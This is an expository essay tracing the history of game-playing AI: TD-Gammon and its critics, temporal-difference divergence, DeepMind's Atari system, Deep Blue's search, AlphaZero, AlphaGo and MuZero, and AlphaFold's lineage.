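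One puzzle was how the network played so well when its estimates were often wrong by about 10 percentage points, since choosing well between two moves can require an accuracy of 1 point or better. The positions a player chooses between are nearly identical, so the network makes nearly the same error on each. If it underrates every option by 10 points, it still ranks them correctly.

This network was only a strong intermediate player. To do better, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, and called the result TD-Gammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports its results against some of the best players in the world:

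| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players, including two former champions | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Version 2.0 had trained for much longer and looked one move further ahead. In a game with dice, 40 games are too few to rank two closely matched players, so the program's effect on expert play is better evidence of its strength. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by advancing a single piece to an exposed but promising spot. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives many times with different dice rolls, and a quieter move with one of the back pieces did better. A few top players tried it and won tournaments,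 and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared from tournament play.

### Pollack and Blair's objection

Tesauro's success puzzled other researchers because self-play had a poor record. A program that plays itself can settle into a narrow style that works against its own play but fails against other opponents. Pollack and Blair (1996), in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, noted that the program had not led to similar breakthroughs in other applications "or even other games". They suspected that much of its success came from the nature of backgammon, and tested this by replacing Tesauro's learning algorithm with about the crudest one available.

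Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, give the full account. They used a network much like Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. Their method, hill-climbing, used neither backpropagation nor temporal differences:

1. Copy the current champion and add a small random number to each weight to make a challenger.
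2. Play the two against each other in pairs of games, using the same dice rolls in both games but swapping the order of play.
3. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Otherwise leave them alone.

The 5% rule limited the damage when a bad challenger won by luck. As training went on, the requirement for a challenger rose to five wins in six games, and later to seven in eight. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences and released to the public. Pollack and Blair's best player reached about 45%. They believed this was about the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks, and concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but "was not essential for its success".

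Pollack and Blair attributed the success to self-play combined with several features of backgammon. The dice produce varied positions, so a program cannot easily keep to a few familiar ones. Draws are impossible, so two copies of a program cannot fall into drawing every game. The lead also changes hands easily. Pollack and Blair had their champion program play out sample positions with 200 sequences of dice rolls each, and found that a player's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% as long as the opposing pieces could still hit each other. The program can therefore learn from almost every move, because almost every move can affect the result. In many other tasks, an early blunder makes the position hopeless, and the program learns nothing from the moves that follow.

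Pollack and Blair used an experiment to support their objection that TD-Gammon's success depended on backgammon itself, and their argument was more careful than people sometimes remember. They called TD-Gammon "a tremendous success" and said that hill-climbing was obviously not as good as reinforcement learning in general. They wanted researchers to test every impressive method against the weakest possible alternative, to find out how much the method contributed to the result. But their evidence came only from backgammon. They said that both methods would clearly fail on other problems of this size, but did not test this.

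### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair's comparison was incomplete because nobody had run the 1992 networks against Pubeval. Tesauro had tested them against Gammontool, and had let Gammontool's own routine finish each game for both sides once the pieces had passed each other. In his reply, *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), Tesauro ran the 1992 networks against Pubeval under Pollack and Blair's conditions. His network with 20 hidden units, the same number as theirs, won 55.7% of 10,000 games, and the one with 40 hidden units won 60.2%.

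Luck brings backgammon scores closer together, so the gap between 45% and nearly 56% reflects a large difference in skill. Tesauro estimated that each percentage point against Pubeval was worth about 35 points in the rating system for human tournaments. That made the gap roughly 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

Tesauro then repeated the hill-climbing experiment, and his version stalled at 41% with its weights still very small. A hidden unit with small weights uses only the middle of its S-shaped curve, which is almost straight, so the network does little more than add up its weighted inputs. It gives each piece on each spot a fixed value, regardless of the rest of the board. But the value of a spot often depends on the other pieces. For example, the spot just outside a player's home area is a useful block early on and a liability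 once the other pieces are home. Pubeval also adds up fixed values, and hill-climbing failed even to equal it. Tesauro took this as a sign that the method had learned nothing more complicated. He offered this as a working hypothesis, and praised the hill-climbing result as surprising in its own right.

The reply showed that Pollack and Blair had not reproduced the 1992 result and that the learning algorithm made a large difference, but it did not show that backgammon was a typical problem. The game must be unusually forgiving if random changes to a few thousand weights can produce a player that wins 40% of its games against a decent program. Tesauro had said much the same in 1995. His networks had first learned fixed values for pieces, which alone were enough to beat a typical human beginner and gave the networks a base for learning subtler ideas. He guessed that fixed values would be far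 less useful in chess and Go, where a piece's worth depends more on the pieces around it. He also thought that games without dice would need some other source of randomness.

### Chess, Go and unstable learning

Results in other games supported that guess. In the 1990s Sebastian Thrun built NeuroChess, which combined temporal-difference learning with a second network trained on 120,000 expert games. It also used hand-designed features and mixed expert moves into its practice games, so it had far more help than Tesauro's first networks. *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* reports that NeuroChess still won only about 13% of its games against GNU-Chess, a freely available program, when both searched equally far ahead. When GNU-Chess searched four moves deep and NeuroChess two, NeuroChess won 11 games out of 2,400.

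*Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, 2001) called its networks a viable alternative to conventional programming. But the networks had been designed around the layout of the Go board and exposed to competent play.

Temporal-difference learning also worked in chess, in a program designed differently from TD-Gammon. *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000) describes KnightCap, which improved from a rating of 1650, typical of a club player, to 2150, a master's level, in 308 games over three days. It searched several moves ahead, scored positions by adding up hand-designed features, and learned by playing opponents on the internet. KnightCap showed that temporal-difference learning was useful outside backgammon, but it had neither a neural network nor self-play, the two things that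 had made TD-Gammon remarkable. Baxter and colleagues wrote of a "lingering disappointment" that nobody had repeated Tesauro's results in other board games.

People also had a theoretical reason to hesitate, because researchers showed in the 1990s that temporal-difference learning can diverge, meaning that its estimates get further and further from the truth. Suppose a program scores position A as *w* and position B as 2*w*, where *w* is a single adjustable weight. A always leads to B, B always leads to the end of the game, and there is no reward, so the right value of *w* is 0. Suppose also that *w* starts at 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and *λ* = 0. The step from A to B moves A's estimate of 1 towards B's estimate of 2, which raises *w* to 1.1. If the program then finishes the game, the next correction moves B's estimate towards 0 and cuts *w* to 0.66, so repeated games bring *w* down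 towards 0. But if the program trains only on the step from A to B, *w* grows by 10% each time and is above 117 after 50 repetitions.

This failure requires three things, which researchers call the deadly triad:

- **Function approximation:** the same weights determine the estimates for many positions, so changing one estimate changes others.
- **Bootstrapping:** the program corrects its estimates towards other estimates and does not wait for final results.
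- **Off-policy learning:** the program trains on a different mix of situations from the one that its current way of playing would produce.

This kind of learning can fail even without a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample has only a few states and no deep network. In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that a program which adds up weighted features and learns from its own play will settle on good estimates, provided its way of playing stays fixed. They found no such guarantee for networks with hidden units. TD-Gammon had hidden units and changed its play as it learned, so the theorem did not cover it. Most researchers sensibly turned to the simpler programs for which they had guarantees.

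### The Atari system

DeepMind, a London AI company, ran the test that changed most researchers' minds. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks to play seven video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. They used convolutional networks, which had just won the ImageNet contest, and reused some of the winners' software. Each network received the last four screen images and estimated the future score for every possible action. After each action, the program adjusted its estimate towards the points it had just received plus a slightly reduced version of its highest estimate for the next screen. This method, called Q-learning, is closely related to Tesauro's.

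Training on a game as it unfolds is risky because consecutive screens are nearly identical and because the program's choices determine which screens come next. If moving left currently looks best, the program will train mostly on the left side of the screen and may never learn that moving right was better. Mnih and colleagues reduced this problem with experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had earlier tried with a small network. The program stored its last million frames of play and trained on random batches of 32 moments from them, so each batch mixed many situations and stages of learning.

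Replay also meant learning from old games, played by earlier versions of the network, so the system had all three parts of the deadly triad. Even so, Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their experiments. Their average scores were as follows:

| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning method | Mnih and colleagues | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
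| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The new system beat the earlier methods in the table, which had used hand-designed features, on every game. It used the same network design and almost identical settings for each one. It beat the human expert on only three games, and did worst in those that reward long-term planning. Mnih and colleagues also compared it with an evolutionary method, a more sophisticated relative of hill-climbing that used a hand-built object detector. The evolutionary method did better only on Space Invaders.

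A larger version appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that it outperformed earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on more than half of the 49. Performance fell sharply when the team switched off experience replay.

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues described "a widespread belief" that TD-Gammon was a special case. They traced it to failed attempts to repeat the program's success in chess, Go and checkers, and cited Pollack and Blair for the idea that the dice might explain why the method worked in backgammon. They took TD-Gammon as their starting point and asked what twenty years of better hardware and larger networks might add. They also overstated its achievement, writing that it had learned entirely by self-play and reached a superhuman level. The version that rivalled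 the champions used hand-designed features, without which the network had reached only an intermediate level.

### What the dispute settled

The Atari results refuted the claim that neural networks could learn from temporal differences only in backgammon. If general acceptance of this dates to 2015, the method's wider use took 23 years to be recognised. Backgammon players had accepted the program's judgement within about three years, and its critics had always admired it.

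The critics were also partly right about why backgammon was easy. The Atari program had no dice to vary its experience, so it chose its actions at random at the start of training and a tenth of the time by the end. Tesauro had predicted that a game without dice would need something similar. The program also needed the replay memory, a much larger network and ten million frames of play. The researchers who failed with chess in the 1990s had less computing power and fewer of these techniques, so their failures were weak evidence of the method's limits.

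The Atari program did not play against itself, so its success had no bearing on Pollack and Blair's claim that self-play and the dynamics of backgammon mattered more than the learning rule. AlphaGo, DeepMind's later Go program, was the more relevant test of self-play. No one worked out how much of TD-Gammon's success was due to backgammon. Each Atari network was also trained for a single game that a computer could replay endlessly, so the results could not show that the method would work outside games.

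As the theorists warned, learning can still diverge when a system combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. The Atari system combined all three and worked, though there was no proof that it would. Because so many systems use all three successfully, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) investigated when the combination causes problems.

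## Deep Blue: a chess victory put down to brute force

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used rules its designers had written for judging positions and special hardware that examined about 200 million positions per second. It did not teach itself chess, as TD-Gammon had taught itself backgammon. Some critics said that the machine had won without thinking, and others said that researchers no longer learned anything from chess programming. Later chess programs provide good evidence on the second claim, but very little on whether Deep Blue was thinking.

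### How a computer searches a game tree

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on. Programmers call a move by one side a ply. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a social history of computer chess, puts a typical master-level game at 84 plies, with an average of 38 legal moves at each. The complete tree would have more than 10<sup>130</sup> branches, far too many for any computer to search.

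The program therefore stops after some number of plies and scores the positions it has reached. A simple scoring rule, or evaluation function, counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then subtracts Black's total from White's. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program stops there:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
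|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9, 6 | 2 |
| C | 6, 4, 7 | 4 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest number in its row. Move B could lead to a score of 9, but only if Black blundered. White should play C, which guarantees at least 4. This rule is called minimax. In a deeper tree, the program works backwards from the final positions, taking the lowest score wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves.

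Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. If the program goes through the table from top to bottom, it first finds that A is worth 3. Black's first reply to B then scores 2, so B cannot be worth more than 2. The program skips the other two replies to B and scores seven positions instead of nine. If it had started with C, it could have dropped A and B after one reply each and scored only five. The order matters far more in deep trees. With 30 moves per position, alpha-beta needs to score only about 54,000 of the 729 million positions six plies ahead if it always tries the best move first.

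Stopping a search at a fixed depth can cause errors in evaluating a position. If the last move searched is a queen capturing a pawn, the program counts a gain of one point, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Programs reduce this problem by searching further from such positions until no captures or checks are pending.

### The machine and the match

Deep Blue grew out of ChipTest, a project that began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. Doctoral student Thomas Anantharaman wrote the original program, and another student, Feng-hsiung Hsu, moved its most time-critical routines onto a custom chip. According to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 magazine article, ChipTest could examine 50,000 positions per second. The 1997 Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 chess chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) estimated that an ordinary computer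 would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one chip did for a single position.

Kasparov won the first match 4–2 in February 1996 but lost the opening game. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called the computer's pawn sacrifice in that game "a wonderful and extremely human move". The rematch ran in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Kasparov won the first game but resigned the second in a position he might have drawn, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. After three draws, he lost the sixth game in 19 moves.

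Speed does not easily explain the improvement between the matches. In the AI part of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue had only doubled in speed. They estimated that, after pruning, each extra ply multiplied the work by four or five, so doubling the speed added about half a ply. By the same arithmetic, a machine a hundred times faster, which Hsu thought IBM could have built, would have searched only about three plies deeper.

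But the grandmasters who watched the match saw a change in the quality of play. Simon and Munakata attributed it mostly to chess knowledge, in the form of a large book of openings and an evaluation function that changed its weights to suit the position. A bishop, for example, might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. They were partly guessing, because IBM preferred to talk about its hardware. If they were right, "brute force" was an incomplete description of Deep Blue even in 1997.

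### Was the machine thinking?

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, in which case it might get bored and ask to talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. By February 1996, Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as people can fly without flapping wings.

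Ensmenger presents this remark as a response to the 1997 victory, but it appears in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report carried by The Spokesman-Review about the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost. According to the report, computers' progress over the previous decade had persuaded Hofstadter that chess was less lofty than music or writing. His change of mind is a clear case of the AI effect, though he was unusually open about it. In the same report, the philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence required consciousness. Simon disagreed. He believed that Deep Blue was thinking, because it recognised and discarded useless lines of play.

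The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a more general reply in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the brain's own operations are presumably unintelligent too. If a grandmaster unconsciously compares a position with 10,000 he has studied, people call it insight because the answer just occurs to him, but a computer making the same comparisons would look blind and laborious. Like Hofstadter, McDermott used the example of flight, but he used it to make the opposite point, that an aeroplane really does fly even though it doesn't flap its wings.

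This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the machine had no intelligence because its search was blind. It does not answer Searle, who required consciousness, and no later chess result could. McDermott himself called Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent, because it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

On its website, IBM said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, objected that it used alpha-beta pruning and evaluation functions, which were among the field's earliest inventions. He suspected that IBM was avoiding the label because years of broken promises had tainted it.

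### Had chess stopped teaching anything?

Researchers had long called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

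He named three human methods that programmers had neglected in favour of computing power:

- **Selecting moves:** people consider only the promising moves, but around 1969 the leading programs began to examine all of them, because early programs had sometimes discarded good ones.
- **Reasoning by analogy:** an early Soviet program rejected a move if a similar move had failed in a parallel position. Later programs rejected the same moves millions of times over.
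- **Dividing the board:** people analyse the two sides of the board partly separately, so they could play almost as well on a board four times as wide. Programs that treated the position as a whole would be unable to search deeply.

McCarthy expected these methods to matter for harder problems, including Go, where a position can have up to 361 moves. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical machines. He later added that someone had told him Deep Blue did select moves deep in its search, which weakens his first example a little. But specialists shared his general complaint. Marsland and Björnsson (1997) wrote in *From MiniMax to Manhattan* that chess programmers had put their effort into search and paid less attention to acquiring and using knowledge.

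Ensmenger explains how this happened. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two kinds of chess program, one that searched every move to a fixed depth and one that selected promising moves. He preferred selection but described in detail the exhaustive method, which was easy to program and became stronger with each new computer. Chess also had prestige, a standard notation, a large literature, numerical ratings and regular tournaments, so researchers could show measurable progress when much of AI could not. After an exhaustive program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the alternatives.

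Ensmenger argues that tournaments rewarded small improvements to one algorithm and distracted researchers from methods that might have taught them more about intelligence. Computers got much better at chess, he writes, "but increasingly no one much cared." IBM dismantled Deep Blue after the match and, he complains, never explained to researchers' satisfaction how it worked, although members of the team published technical accounts in 1999 and 2002. He shows convincingly that the field narrowed, but his history cannot show that researchers would have learned more from another game. His claim that computer chess had no "second act" soon went out of date.

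### AlphaZero and later engines

For two decades after 1997, the best chess programs kept Deep Blue's general design while running on ordinary processors. Stockfish, a leading free program, combined alpha-beta search with hand-designed features. DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and used the same learning method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it worked:

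1. A neural network looks at a position, estimates the result of the game and gives each legal move a probability.
2. The program explores many lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. It then plays a move, usually one that it has explored often.
3. After each game against itself, the program adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to the shares of the search that the moves received. If the network gave a move 20% but the search spent 60% of its effort there, training raises the 20%.

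In the first published match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. Some people argued that the fixed limit of one minute per move had put Stockfish at a disadvantage. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) therefore provides better evidence. It reports 1,000 games in which each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

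AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining only about one ten-thousandth as many positions. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish outscored AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as long to think.

These results support McCarthy's view that programs could play champion-level chess by selecting moves well, but not his hope that this would need little computation. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games, and trained the chess network for about nine hours on some 2.9 billion positions (counting repeats). AlphaZero examined fewer positions during a game partly because so much computation had gone into its training. It still examined far more than a human player does. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told VentureBeat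 and other reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision.

Chess also became useful to science again. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although it had not been trained on human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts that were new to people and tested whether four of the world's top grandmasters could learn them from examples. Simon and Munakata had recommended in 1997 that systems like Deep Blue learn from their own analyses, so this later work was closer to their proposal than to Deep Blue.

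Fast search also remained in use. In 2020 Stockfish's developers announced that they had added a neural network to evaluate positions. *ChessQA* (2025), a test of language models' understanding of chess, cites the announcement. They kept the alpha-beta search and made the network small enough to run quickly on ordinary processors. Modern Stockfish therefore resembles Deep Blue more than AlphaZero does, though Stockfish and Deep Blue both took minimax and pruning from work done in the 1950s. Deep Blue's special chips had little influence on Stockfish or AlphaZero.

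### More computation per answer

Since 2024, language models have provided another reason to take computation seriously. OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, and its accuracy rose when it had more time to reason. Other systems generate many answers and choose among them. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one right answer about 97% of the time. The gain depends on recognising the right answer. The result of a finished chess game is easy to check, but the answers to many other questions are not.

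A model that reasons in words resembles Deep Blue only in a general way. It does not normally build a tree of an opponent's replies, and it has no minimax rule to guarantee the best choice among the positions it has scored. AlphaZero is a better comparison because it combined search with learned judgement. Silver and colleagues found in 2017 that it gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, which suggests better judgement can make additional search more valuable.

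The critics were therefore right that Deep Blue was a poor model for later AI. Its chips and hand-tuned evaluation had few direct successors, and exhaustive search could not have mastered Go. But many experts had underestimated how much computation could achieve in chess. Shannon expected an exhaustive program to be slow and weak. Simon, who had forecast in 1957 that a computer would become champion, admitted in 1996 that he had not foreseen the role of brute force. After Kasparov won the 1996 match, McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, and Seirawan expected Kasparov to win the rematch easily. Richard Sutton later wrote his essay "The Bitter Lesson" about such misjudgements.

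## AlphaGo: a result said to hold only for games

AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat a professional Go player in October 2015 and one of the world's best players five months later. Many people had expected such a win to take another decade, and hardly anyone called it a small achievement. But some doubted it would lead to progress outside games, because most problems there lack Go's convenient features.

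### Why Go resisted search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), who introduced AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimated that a game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 options for each. That makes roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible lines of play, far more than in chess.

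Chess programs avoid searching the whole game tree by stopping early and scoring the position, but this scoring failed in Go, where all the stones are worth the same. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech retrospective, explains that the lead depends on which groups of stones will survive and connect, so programs could not even calculate which side was ahead.

In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom found a partial solution, Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, and rates each move by how often it leads to a win. It then plays more of these games from the moves that are doing well. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs. According to a history of computer Go from the University of Alberta, they could beat top professionals when given four free stones at the start, but lost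 when given three.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two convolutional networks. The policy network proposes moves, and the value network estimates who will win. DeepMind trained them in three stages:

1. **Imitation:** the policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions. It was right 57.0% of the time on held-out positions, while the best network from any other group managed 44.4%.
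2. **Reinforcement:** a copy of this network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The only reward came at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training made the moves from won games a little more likely and the moves from lost games a little less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
3. **Judgement:** the value network learned to predict the winner of games that the improved copy played against itself.

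The third stage failed at first. The researchers trained the value network on complete human games, in which successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result, and the network memorised the games. Its error was about twice as large on new positions (0.37) as on its training positions (0.19). They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, and the two errors were almost equal, at about 0.23.

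During a game, AlphaGo explored many lines of play from the current position. At each step it followed the move with the highest value of *Q* + *P*/(1 + *N*), a formula simplified here by omitting a scaling factor. *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move, *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it, and *Q* is the average result of those tries, from −1 to 1. Suppose move A has a *P* of 0.4 and an average result of 0.10 after nine tries, so its total is 0.10 + 0.4/10 = 0.14. Move B has a *P* of 0.2 and no tries yet, so its total is 0 + 0.2/1 = 0.2 and the search tries B. If the result is −0.05, B's total falls to −0.05 + 0.2/2 = 0.05, and the search goes back to A.

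When its search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played from there to the end. At the end of its thinking time, it played the move it had tried most often in the search.

In 2016 AlphaGo still depended on human games, because its search worked better with the network trained only to imitate people than with the stronger one that had improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues thought the reason was that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best one.

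AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, but the largest version in regular use ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, pointed out that in DeepMind's own tests, adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. With a single graphics chip, it would have been only slightly better than its best rivals, if at all. Computing power therefore explains much of AlphaGo's lead, but not all of it, because the policy network without search won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

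### The matches and the forecasts

Fan Hui, a professional who had won the last three European championships, played AlphaGo in London in October 2015. He lost all five formal games and won two of five faster informal ones. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016.

Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 international titles, studied those games. He judged that the program played like a top amateur and predicted that he would crush it. But DeepMind had five more months to improve the program, with advice from Fan Hui. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one.

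The best-known move of the match was the 37th of the second game, played by AlphaGo. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recounts that commentators almost unanimously said no human would have played it, and that DeepMind's engineers put the chance at 1 in 10,000. Lee had assumed that the program only calculated probabilities, but after this move he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won, was just as improbable by the program's estimate.

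DeepMind's paper said that people had believed a win over a professional to be "at least a decade away". Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* repeated this, and Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still attributed the belief to many experts. But Brundage knew of no proper survey of experts, and the individual forecasts varied widely:

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
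|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, extending the trend in programs' strength | Superhuman play in four years | He was about one year out |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | A win without free stones in perhaps ten years | Fan Hui lost about a year and a half later |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, who had built a nearly perfect poker program | Superhuman play in at most five years | Lee Sedol lost the next year |
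| Early 2016 | Lee Sedol | He would win easily | He lost 4–1 |

People who followed the technical work were less surprised. Irpan (2016) wrote on the day the paper appeared that there had been "a clear roadmap". By 2014 a network could already predict 55% of expert moves, and the obvious next step was to combine such a network with tree search, if someone could make it fast enough. Facebook had also combined the two. Its program, described in a paper of November 2015, beat the Go program Pachi more than 95% of the time, and MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* suggested that humans might be about to lose their lead.

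### The domain objection at its strongest

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, without human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind wrote that the program had started as a blank slate, and that pure reinforcement learning could succeed even in the hardest domains.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought this claimed far too much. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) listed what the programmers had built in: the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, and the convolutional layers. They had also exploited the board's symmetry for Go, but not for chess, where it would have done harm. The finished program could not play on a smaller board, or try to lose, without retraining. He concluded that DeepMind's results showed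 only that the method might suffice for "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games".

Alex Irpan came to a similar view from inside the field. Irpan (2018), who worked on reinforcement learning at Google Brain, looked at its successes and asked what they had in common. His list and Marcus's together give the features that make Go convenient:

- **Full information and no chance:** both players see the whole board, and a move always has the same effect.
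- **Known rules:** a computer can simulate the game exactly.
- **Unlimited experience:** the program can play millions of games at little cost.
- **Self-play:** the program always has an opponent at its own level.
- **A clear result:** every game ends in a win or a loss, and the program has no way to cheat the score.

Irpan thought that each feature on his list made success more likely, but that none was essential. Few problems outside games had many of these features, and he could find only two practical uses of deep reinforcement learning, both at Google: saving power in data centres and designing neural networks. The method was also unreliable. When he trained a program ten times on one of the simplest tasks available, balancing a simulated pendulum, it failed three times, although the runs differed only in their random starting conditions.

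This was a better objection than "it only works for games" because it was specific about which features mattered. Researchers could remove them one at a time and see whether the method still worked.

### Removing the features one at a time

TD-Gammon had already shown with a dice game that chance was not a serious obstacle, and later systems showed that hidden information was not one either. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, players see only part of the map and must act continuously. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar, which first imitated human games and then trained against versions of itself, ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players. The same year OpenAI Five, which learned by self-play alone, beat the reigning world champions at a slightly restricted version of Dota 2.

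DeepMind's MuZero, also from 2019, did not need to be given the rules either. It learned from experience to predict the consequences of its moves, and searched using those predictions. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on the Atari games. Marcus had expected that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero needed less than AlphaZero in one important respect, the rules, though its designers still built in the tree search, and it still trained on millions of simulated games.

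By 2020, three items on the list looked helpful but not essential: full information, the absence of chance, and known rules. All these systems still played games, with unlimited practice and a clear score.

### What AlphaFold inherited

DeepMind's most celebrated success outside games is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Researchers test such programs in a contest called CASP, where entrants predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2018 the first AlphaFold produced good structures for 24 of the 43 hardest cases, compared with 14 for the next best method. In 2020 the redesigned AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where scores of about 90 are comparable to laboratory results. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’…“알파고 대국, AGI 촉진 불꽃* lists AlphaFold among AlphaGo's successors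 and notes the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry that followed. Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the prize, and David Baker won the other half for designing new proteins.

AlphaFold used very few of AlphaGo's techniques, although Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo had shown that the techniques to tackle real scientific problems now existed. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over several decades, and from the sequences of related proteins. It had no opponent, used no tree search and did not learn by trial and error. Chris Maddison, a member of the original AlphaGo team, says in VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo* that the core technology, by which he means neural networks, has not changed since. He is right, but nearly every successful AI system since 2012 has been built on neural networks.

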